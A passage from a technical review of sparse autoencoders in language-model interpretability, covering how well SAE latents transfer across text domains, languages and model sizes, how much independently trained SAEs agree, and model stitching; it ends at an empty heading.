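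Training on chat data helped. The original SAEs had been trained on the chat model's activations, but only on web text formatted as user prompts. Further training on chats closed about half of the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe, and training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked about as well. This agrees with the earlier finding that an SAE trained on chat logs represents refusal better than one trained on web text, but here even the chat-trained SAEs did worse than the linear probe.

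Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These probes can use everything the SAE retains, so choosing the wrong latents can't explain their losses. The table shows how far AUC fell compared with a probe on the real activations:

| SAE | Familiar text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss on new text is 27 times as large as on familiar text for the original SAE, and 16 times as large for the fine-tuned one. The SAE may discard directions that are redundant on familiar text but useful on new text. A test on familiar text would then hardly show the damage. This is a limit of the SAE's coverage, unlike the missed latents in the answerability study.

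The comparison has two weaknesses. The linear probe was nearly perfect, so the latents could at best have tied with it. The researchers had also used SAE latents to clean the data. For example, one latent for question marks separated the two groups because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such clues probably helped the linear probe on new text too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* shows that inspecting the text that most activates a linear probe can reveal similar problems.

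Smith and colleagues are unsure why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may represent those concepts poorly. An SAE can also have good latents for misleading clues, so a probe restricted to a few latents may still choose the wrong ones.

### A "living room" latent that doesn't fire on French

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* includes eight tests in which the text changed but the labels kept their meaning. Three changed the language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters, and two used existing harder versions of grammar and reasoning tasks. The researchers used the original data to choose latents from a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Probes using these latents often did worse on the changed text than ordinary linear probes did.

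One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English version than on any other and did not fire on the French one at all. Its label was right for English but incomplete, because the latent responded mainly to English.

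The researchers also checked whether misleading latents caused the drop. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. In two tasks, going from eight latents to the top-ranked one raised AUC on the changed text by 0.024 and 0.052, which is small compared with the total drop. At least in the living-room task, performance seems to drop mainly because the relevant latent itself doesn't transfer.

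### Why some studies favour latents

Earlier work was more encouraging. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), a preliminary study from Anthropic, used latents to detect requests related to biological weapons. According to Heindrich and colleagues, the latents were competitive with linear probes and could generalize well to other languages in some settings. But they were brittle, and even a mismatch in format between the training data for the model, the SAE and the probe could make them perform worse.

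That study used a single dataset, and its raw-activation baseline may have been too weak. For both latents and raw activation entries, it used the highest value reached anywhere in the prompt. That value shows whether a latent's pattern appeared, but it means little for a raw entry because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary.

A better comparison lets a linear probe learn which tokens matter:

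$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_s}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the probe detects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text but the ordinary methods still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could use the whole text too. More than half of the apparent gain from using latents across the text therefore came from restricting the ordinary methods to the last token.

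The same issue affects the most favourable results. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each latent's values over all tokens, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on the results for every latent in the dictionary. On tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic messages, these classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat linear probes. But the linear probes read only the last token. If an insult comes early in a long message, a latent for insults can add to its total even if it is inactive at the last token.

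Gallifant and colleagues also used the whole dictionary, with 16,000 to 131,000 latents, whereas Heindrich and colleagues used at most five. A large set is more likely to include latents that work in the new domain, so choosing the right ones matters less, but it is also much harder to interpret. A classifier with thousands of weights can succeed even if no single latent keeps its meaning, so its success doesn't show that a person could rely on the latents' labels.

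Even with this method, toxicity classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15–20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Classifiers that used the whole dictionary had the best peak scores across languages, but those that used small sets of latents chosen by mean difference had higher average scores and varied less. Still, the result shows that some of what the latents represent is shared between languages, which the "living room" latent alone would not suggest.

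The researchers ran each question through Gemma-2-2B and used its SAE latents to predict whether the larger Gemma-2-9B chat model would answer correctly. These predictions were nearly as accurate as those made from the larger model's own latents, and sometimes more accurate. But each SAE was used only on the model it was made for, so this was not a test of moving a probe or a dictionary between models. Some questions are probably hard for both models, which could explain much of the result.

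Transfer probably also depends on the type of concept. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from reading the whole prompt, and they suggest that the chat model concentrates information about harmfulness in the token that ends the user's turn. Toxic words may be more spread out. Latents seem most likely to transfer when a concept appears in similar ways across domains, which is truer of toxic language than of answerability.

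### New combinations of known concepts

So far, the new text has differed in subject, language or format. It can also combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that SAEs are especially likely to fail here. An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one quick pass, using weights that suit the combinations in its training data. Iterative sparse coding instead solves a new problem for every activation:

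$$\mathbf{h}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{h}}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$$

The algorithm they use, FISTA, starts with every latent at zero. It adjusts all of them to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinks them slightly and sets the smallest to zero, then repeats these steps. If one latent already explains part of the activation, later steps can reduce or switch off another that had responded to the same part. A standard encoder computes its latents in a single pass, so it can't make these later adjustments.

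In their toy example, two of three concepts are active at a time, and each activation has only two entries. The training data contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The task is to detect whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5.

To see what can go wrong, let the three concepts write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The activation is

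$$\mathbf{x} = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3)$$

A ReLU latent that reads the first entry gives the exact strength of concept 1 on all the training data. When concept 3 is absent, the entry equals $z_1$. When concept 1 is absent, the entry is negative or zero, so the ReLU outputs zero. Suppose concepts 1 and 3 now occur together for the first time, with strengths 0.9 and 0.6. The activation is (0.3, −0.6), so the latent outputs 0.3 instead of 0.9 and the detector misses concept 1. A linear probe on the first entry also misses it.

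Sparse coding can still find the answer if it has the right dictionary and allows only non-negative strengths. Every set of strengths that reproduces (0.3, −0.6) has the form $(0.3 + c,\; c - 0.6,\; c)$. None can be negative, so $c$ must be at least 0.6, and the smallest total comes from $c = 0.6$, which gives the true strengths of 0.9, 0 and 0.6. (The penalty $\lambda$ would shrink them slightly.)

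The researchers then ran larger experiments with 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts. In training, concept 1 occurred only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the test only with concepts from the other half. With the true dictionary, sparse coding detected concept 1 with an accuracy of about 0.97 at every size. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding could also learn a good dictionary itself, and it scored 0.92 compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more concepts, the learned dictionary got worse and sparse coding scored below the linear probe.

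The main obstacle for SAEs turned out to be the dictionary, not the encoder. When the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with iterative sparse coding, the results barely improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. More training data didn't solve this for SAEs either. The toy example shows a real weakness of one-pass encoders, but fixing the encoder alone wouldn't be enough. As Dorrell's "labrador" example suggested, concepts that occur together in training can distort the dictionary.

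Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on real activations, using eight text-classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE latents | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38 | 95.79 |

Sparse coding scored highest on both models, but it beat the real activations by only 0.17 percentage points on each. On Gemma-2-2B, it led the SAE by about 1.2 points and beat it on all eight tasks. These results show that the method is practical with 16,384 latents, but they don't test the main argument, because the training and test texts came from the same distribution and the test texts contained no new combinations of concepts.

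The harmful-intent study is more directly relevant to the argument because it paired harmful requests with jailbreaks that the probe had never seen. The linear probe still scored about 0.999, so a linear detector in a real model can work on new combinations. But harmful intent may be unusually easy to detect, and Smith and colleagues didn't control which combinations the SAE had seen. A stricter test would remove one combination from an SAE's training text, such as medical passages in French, while keeping other French text and English medical text. Researchers could then check whether the latents for French and for medicine both still fire on French medical passages.

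## Would two SAEs trained alike find the same features?

Two SAEs trained on the same model and identical text can have only 30% of their latents in common if their weights start from different random values, which a number called the seed determines. So if a medical SAE and a web SAE for that model also share only 30%, the difference in training text may not be the cause. A claim that features do or don't transfer between domains therefore needs to be compared with how much two SAEs agree when only the seed differs.

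### Matching two dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to work out which latent in one SAE corresponds to which in the other. They usually compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. One-to-one matching gives every latent a single partner and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

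$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\; \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are the directions of latents in the two SAEs. For example, suppose one SAE has latents A, B and C, another has P, Q and R, and the cosines are:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A is paired with Q. B and C are both closest to P, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing C with P and B with R gives 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50, while pairing B with P and C with R gives 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. The first pairing is used because its total is higher. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, A and C match but B doesn't. A simpler method lets several latents share a nearest neighbour, so all three would match. On real SAEs the two methods give nearly the same result.

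### When only the seed differs

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched latents between SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared about 30%.

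Adding more SAEs to the comparison reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The latents that fired most rarely tended to lack counterparts, though some frequent latents lacked them too.

Unmatched latents can still be easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to fire on fragments of words. Both SAEs were trained on the same text. If the first had been trained on legal text and the second on web text, a reader could easily have attributed the citation latent to the legal text.

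Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima. Training from different starting points can produce different dictionaries that reconstruct activations about equally well. Overlap fell when they made the dictionary wider or allowed more active latents per token, and rose when they trained longer.

The type of SAE also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports 94% agreement between ReLU SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 small. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same model, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Both research groups compared only decoder directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's.

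| SAEs compared | Latents | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| TopK, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| TopK, GPT-2 small | 16,384 | about 75% |
| ReLU, GPT-2 small | various, same size in each pair | 94% |

With baselines this far apart, an overlap of 50% between a medical SAE and a web SAE could be unusually high or unusually low. One has to measure the baseline for the same model, SAE type and width. If $S(a,b)$ is the share matched between SAEs trained on texts $a$ and $b$ with different seeds, the effect of the text is roughly

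$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,S(\text{web},\text{web}) + S(\text{med},\text{med})\,] - S(\text{web},\text{med})$$

In a small set of experiments on GPT-2 small, SAEs with 12,288 latents matched about 55% of their latents across seeds when both were trained on OpenWebText or both on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When one SAE was trained on each, the match fell to about 15%, so the effect by this formula is about 40 percentage points. Even between the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, the match was only 29%. These tests used few seeds and one small model, but they suggest that the training text can matter more than the seed.

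The seeds must differ in all of these comparisons, because SAEs with the same initialization can end up with similar latents in similar positions. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so two Gemma Scope dictionaries may look more alike than two independently initialized ones would. The same problem arises when comparing a general SAE with a fine-tuned copy of it.

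### Why a larger dictionary doesn't contain a smaller one

The two SAEs should also have the same width. If larger dictionaries simply added latents to smaller ones, a difference in width would do little harm, since every latent in the smaller dictionary would have a match. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure it calls SAE stitching. (This is different from a stitch between two models.)

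An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Most of the larger SAE's other latents increased the error when added, because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. The researchers had to replace the smaller SAE's corresponding latents with these.

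The paper uses coloured shapes to show why the old latents can disappear. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one per combination, and use only one for the same square. This is sparser, but the larger SAE no longer has a latent for "blue".

To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the model. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the first SAE's latents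 aren't just combinations of simpler ones.

The same experiments also suggest that 0.7 is not a universal threshold. For GPT-2, latents with a maximum cosine below 0.7 tended to add new information. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the dividing line was about 0.4. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 can therefore carry overlapping information even though a 0.7 threshold counts them as different.

### How much text does it take?

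Two SAEs may also learn different features because one was trained on too little text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measures this for four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. The researchers trained them on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens of web text and used the longest run as the reference.

The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings agree. "Strict match" also requires both cosines to be at least 0.7.

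| Training tokens | Average shortfall in loss recovered | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference after 5 million tokens, when almost no latents matched strictly. Scores for detecting concepts with a single latent were also similar at every budget. Strict matches were still rising at 50 million tokens. They reached 47% for ReLU SAEs on the same model, but 18% for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B.

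Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing. In one pair with a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the 5-million-token run fired on words about cancer, diseases and research. Its partner in the reference run fired on mathematical expressions, code and lists, so the medical label would be wrong for it.

Even the strict figures may overstate the overlap between independent runs. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, such as 1,507. This would almost never happen by chance in a dictionary with thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same weights.

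The smaller runs may also have had fewer training steps. The researchers describe the number of steps as fixed, but also say they used each activation once. In batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for 500 million. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than more varied text.

O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs on 49 million tokens, close to the number at which only 29% of latents matched here. The text and SAE type were different, so that figure might not apply to the medical SAEs. Still, good reconstruction is no reason to assume that a second medical SAE would contain the same latents.

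### Four conditions for agreement, and the one a new domain breaks

The same paper proves that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will approach the one trained on all of it as the data grows, apart from the order of the latents. The proof needs four conditions:

1. Both runs have the same objective, which includes the type of SAE, the preprocessing, the loss and how much weight each kind of activation gets.
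2. With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss on the whole population, for every possible setting of the SAE's weights.
3. Training gets close to the best possible solution for its sample.
4. All the best solutions for the population contain the same encoder and decoder directions, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

The researchers apply the theorem to samples of one body of text. Applying it to a change of domain is an inference, but a fairly direct one. The expected loss on text with distribution $P$ is

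$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim P}\,[\mathcal{L}_\theta(\mathbf{x})]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the SAE's weights. Medical text and web text have different distributions, so $R_{\text{med}}$ and $R_{\text{web}}$ are different functions, usually with different best dictionaries. This breaks the first condition. Each SAE can approach the best dictionary for its own text, but more data gives the two no reason to approach each other.

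If a condition is broken, the guarantee no longer holds, but features that are common in both domains may still get similar latents. Training a medical SAE and a web SAE on more text would test the inference. If they differ only because they were trained on too little text, their overlap should rise towards the same-domain baseline. If the domain is responsible, the overlap should level off below that baseline.

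Another experiment in the paper shows how much the weighting can matter. Instead of sampling activations at random, the researchers selected ones that lay far from those already chosen, which favoured unusually large activations. With 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on this selection scored 0.023 lower on loss recovered than those trained on random samples. Cutting the random sample by 99%, from 500 million tokens to 5 million, had lowered the score by only 0.007.

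The results with different seeds suggest that the third or fourth condition often fails even within one domain. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still reappeared in almost no other run.

### Do the unstable latents matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues report the most reassuring results. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their main setting, about half of the latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. JumpReLU SAEs, the type that O'Neill and colleagues used for medicine, had only 3–5% unstable latents.

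The researchers switched off random sets of stable and unstable latents to measure how much each group contributes. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those fire less than half as often. Even so, removing unstable latents changed reconstruction and next-token loss only slightly, while removing stable ones did much more damage.

Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned spelling more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents. One unstable latent fired on words containing "bron" or "bro" in medical contexts. It seems to depend on those few letters, though a person might label it "bronchial disease".

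Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. A second three-latent example shows how this can happen. Let one SAE's latents write along the axes $\mathbf{a}_1 = (1,0,0)$, $\mathbf{a}_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $\mathbf{a}_3 = (0,0,1)$, and let another's write along

$$\mathbf{b}_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \mathbf{b}_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \quad \mathbf{b}_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

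The best one-to-one matching gives every pair a cosine of 0.67, so no latent reaches the 0.7 threshold. But both sets of latents span the same three-dimensional subspace.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as that run's own. The researchers reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was partly reproducible.

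This explains how individual latents can be unstable without being noise, but it doesn't make the instability harmless. The unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) equal to 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average direction, so some agreement is expected by chance.

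Gerasimov and colleagues tested average effects on broad text, but not whether unstable latents matter for a particular rare behaviour. A latent with a small effect on average scores can still be important, as with refusal in the Qwen comparison.

Stability is still a useful check on automatic explanations. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, explanations could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. They also built a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the most reproducible ones and training briefly. This preserved explained variance but required training several SAEs first.

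### What to compare across domains

How to compare two SAEs depends on what will be reused. Single latents matter most when carrying labels from one dictionary to another, as in the cancer example. Besides comparing directions, one should run both SAEs on the same text and check that matched latents fire on the same tokens.

If a latent has no match in the other SAE, comparing subspaces can help show whether that SAE lacks the information or spreads it over several latents. The comparison must use a small group of latents, such as those that fire on drug names. A dictionary with 16,384 latents will normally span all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, so comparing whole dictionaries would show perfect agreement for almost any pair.

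A shared subspace doesn't guarantee that the latents are equally usable. In the example above, rebuilding $\mathbf{a}_1$ from the second dictionary takes $\tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{b}_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{b}_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{b}_3$. Latents in a standard SAE can't have negative strengths, so the closest reconstruction leaves out $\mathbf{b}_2$ and misses a ninth of the squared length of $\mathbf{a}_1$. A concept that one SAE represents with a single latent would take two latents in the other, and neither would be specific to that concept.

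For most practical purposes, the best way to start comparing SAEs is probably to test whether each one can detect a given concept in new text, and how many latents it needs. This directly tests what an auditor would rely on, and doesn't require the two dictionaries to divide up the activations in the same way. The test should still be repeated with several seeds. The Qwen refusal result held for SAEs on both the base and the chat model, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A single latent found in one medical SAE but not in one web SAE is much weaker evidence, because another seed might have reversed the result.

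## Can a dictionary be moved to a larger model?

You can compare the directions of two SAEs trained on the same model, even if their latents differ, because both describe the same residual stream. Models of different sizes don't share a residual stream, so you can't simply copy a dictionary from one to the other. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 entries per token, and Gemma-2-9B's has 3,584. Adding 1,280 zeros to each encoder direction would let the smaller model's encoder run on the larger model, but it would treat the first 2,304 entries of the 9B model's activation as if they came from the 2B model.

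A stitch can translate the directions instead. Chen, Merullo and colleagues used one to compute an SAE for the larger model directly from the smaller model's SAE (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025). The transferred SAEs were much better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. So far they look more useful as a starting point for training than as finished dictionaries.

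### Two maps and a new set of weights

Chen and colleagues used pairs of models from the same family, which share a tokenizer. They ran both models on the same text and recorded, for each token, the activation $\mathbf{x}$ in the small model and $\mathbf{y}$ in the large one. They then fitted one map up and one map down:

$$T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{P}_\uparrow\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{P}_\downarrow\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{b}_\downarrow$$

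The training loss for a token has four terms, each a mean squared error (MSE):

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} =\;& \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x}),\,\mathbf{y}) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(\mathbf{y}),\,\mathbf{x}) \\ &+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x})),\,\mathbf{x}) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(\mathbf{y})),\,\mathbf{y})\end{aligned}$$

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's real activation. The last two train the maps so that applying one and then the other recovers the original activation, and the researchers set the weight $\alpha$ on these terms to 1. Training on next-token loss would have required backpropagating through the later layers of both models, and matching activations worked well enough.

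The Gemma experiment mapped layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 33 of the 9B model, the layer whose activations were, by a linear measure, most closely related to the small model's. The training text was 180,000 OpenWebText samples of up to 128 tokens each, or at most about 23 million tokens in total.

The moved SAE maps the large model's activation down, applies the old SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Both maps are linear apart from a constant, so they can be absorbed into the SAE's weights. In the notation used earlier, the new SAE is

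$$\begin{aligned}\mathbf{W}'_{\text{enc}} &= \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{P}_\downarrow, & \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} &= \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_\downarrow + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}},\\ \mathbf{W}'_{\text{dec}} &= \mathbf{P}_\uparrow\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}, & \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} &= \mathbf{P}_\uparrow\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_\uparrow\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$, including any thresholds, stays the same. The new SAE has the same latents in the same order, so each latent can keep its label if the maps are accurate.

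Suppose a small model has two activations per token and an SAE with two latents, "drug name" along (1, 0) and "number" along (0, 1). A larger model has three activations. It represents numbers in the first, drug names in the second at twice the size, and something the small model doesn't represent in the third. The ideal maps to the small model and back are $T_\downarrow(\mathbf{y}) = (y_2/2,\; y_1)$ and $T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x}) = (x_2,\; 2x_1,\; 0)$. The moved "drug name" latent reads along (0, 0.5, 0) and writes along (0, 2, 0). For the activation (3, 4, 5), "drug name" has the value 2, "number" has the value 3, and the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0). Both labels are correct, but the reconstruction lacks the third entry, which accounts for half of the activation's squared length.

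### How much of the larger model a moved SAE explains

Chen and colleagues tested the maps without an SAE by building hybrid models that run the early layers of the small model, map the activation to the large model's space, and run the large model's remaining layers. They also mapped the large model's activations to the small model's space and back before running the rest of the large model. The table gives the next-token loss in each case.

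| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small-to-large hybrid | Large model after round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

The Gemma hybrid has a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model, so its perplexity is about 2.5 times as high. The paper attributes the hybrids' losses to the weaker model, which limits what the rest of the network can do. This explanation fits GPT-2, where the hybrid is almost exactly as good as the small model, but it can't fully account for Gemma, where the hybrid does much worse than the 2B model alone.

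The next table shows the original SAEs on the small models and the SAEs moved to the large models without further training. "Unexplained" is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses.

| Pair | Unexplained, original | Unexplained, moved | Added loss, original | Added loss, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

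The moved Gemma SAE leaves twice the share of variance unexplained that the original SAE does on the smaller model, at nearly the same L0 (75 compared with 77). Because these figures come from two different models, they don't show how much worse the moved SAE is than one trained on the 9B model.

### The rank limit

Part of the loss is unavoidable. The map from the 9B model to the small model turns 3,584 numbers into 2,304, so changes along at least 1,280 independent directions in the 9B model's residual stream have no effect on any latent. The moved SAE's reconstructions also vary along at most 2,304 dimensions. Adding latents to the small model's SAE before moving it wouldn't help, because even a million latents would be computed from the same 2,304 numbers. If the 9B model represented some behaviour only along the directions the map discards, the moved dictionary would not detect it.

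Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so the missing directions, which are 36% of the total, may not hold 36% of the variance. The round trip gives a better estimate of how much the rank limit raises the loss, since it also passes every activation through the smaller width. It adds 0.30 to the loss for Gemma, 0.15 for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2, while the moved SAEs add 0.85, 2.16 and 0.96. The rank limit might therefore explain about a third of the added loss for Gemma but very little of it for the other two pairs.

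The first table suggests another cause. The map up gives a loss of 3.28 when it starts from the 2B model's own activation and 2.66 when it starts from a 9B activation that has been mapped down. Since the map is the same, the mapped-down activation must contain useful information that the 2B model's own activation lacks. The round-trip terms in the training loss encourage this. An SAE trained on the 2B model's own activations wasn't trained to represent the extra information, so it probably discards much of it. Chen and colleagues don't test this, but it would explain why the moved SAEs do so much worse than the round trip.

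### Using the moved SAE as a starting point

Further training on the large model can repair all of this, because the weights can then use every direction. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, starting either from random weights or from a moved Pythia-70M SAE. Starting from the moved SAE took about 30–50% less compute to reach an explained variance of around 90%. This includes the compute for fitting the stitch, which is roughly 1% of that for a full SAE training run.

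Moving an SAE saves compute only if somebody already has one for the small model. By the paper's estimates, training that SAE takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, while a full run on the larger model takes $1.2 \times 10^{17}$. Saving half of the larger run would not make up for training the small model's SAE, so training one only to move it would use more compute overall. The estimates leave out the compute needed to run the language models to collect activations.

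The advantage may shrink in longer runs. The researchers fitted a curve of the form $AC^{-\beta}$ to the SAE's loss after compute $C$. On Pythia, $\beta$ was 0.14 for moved starts and 0.16 for random ones. On GPT-2, it was 0.10 for moved starts and 0.15 for random ones. The loss therefore falls more slowly from a moved start, although the fits are rough and are based on fairly small runs. Moved starts also inherit the small SAE's dead latents.

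Whether the old labels can be kept depends partly on how far the latents drift during this training. Their writing directions turned less when training started from the moved dictionary than when it started from random values. But the paper doesn't check whether the old labels still fit afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that an old dictionary can reduce the training a new one needs, more than it shows that the old dictionary itself can be reused.

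### Which latents keep their role

To find out which latents move well, Chen and colleagues compared each latent's contribution to the next-token prediction before and after the move. For latent $i$ at token $t$, the measure is

$$\text{Corr}_t\big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,v_i(t{+}1),\;\; f'_i(\mathbf{y}_t)\,v'_i(t{+}1)\big)$$

where $v_i(t{+}1)$ is how strongly the latent's writing direction promotes the token that actually comes next, and the primes mark the moved version. A high correlation means that the latent pushes towards the right token on the same occasions in both models.

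GPT-2's latents were sorted into structural and semantic groups using sentences rewritten with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent counted as structural if it fired on every version, as a latent for the last comma in a list would. All other latents, such as one for food, counted as semantic.

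Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents were more likely to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings, while the directions for basic language structure stay similar. This is discouraging for a medical dictionary, because most of the latents people want from it are semantic.

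A few latents have a known function inside the model. Two in GPT-2 small seem to regulate how confident the next-token prediction is, without favouring particular words. Both kept their identifying properties when moved to GPT-2 medium. A third latent changes how much an attention head (a part that copies information between tokens) attends to the first token. In the larger model, it kept this effect on one head but had the opposite effect on another. Three latents are too few for a general conclusion, but the third shows that a latent can keep its old role in a larger model and gain a new one.

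### Probes and steering vectors

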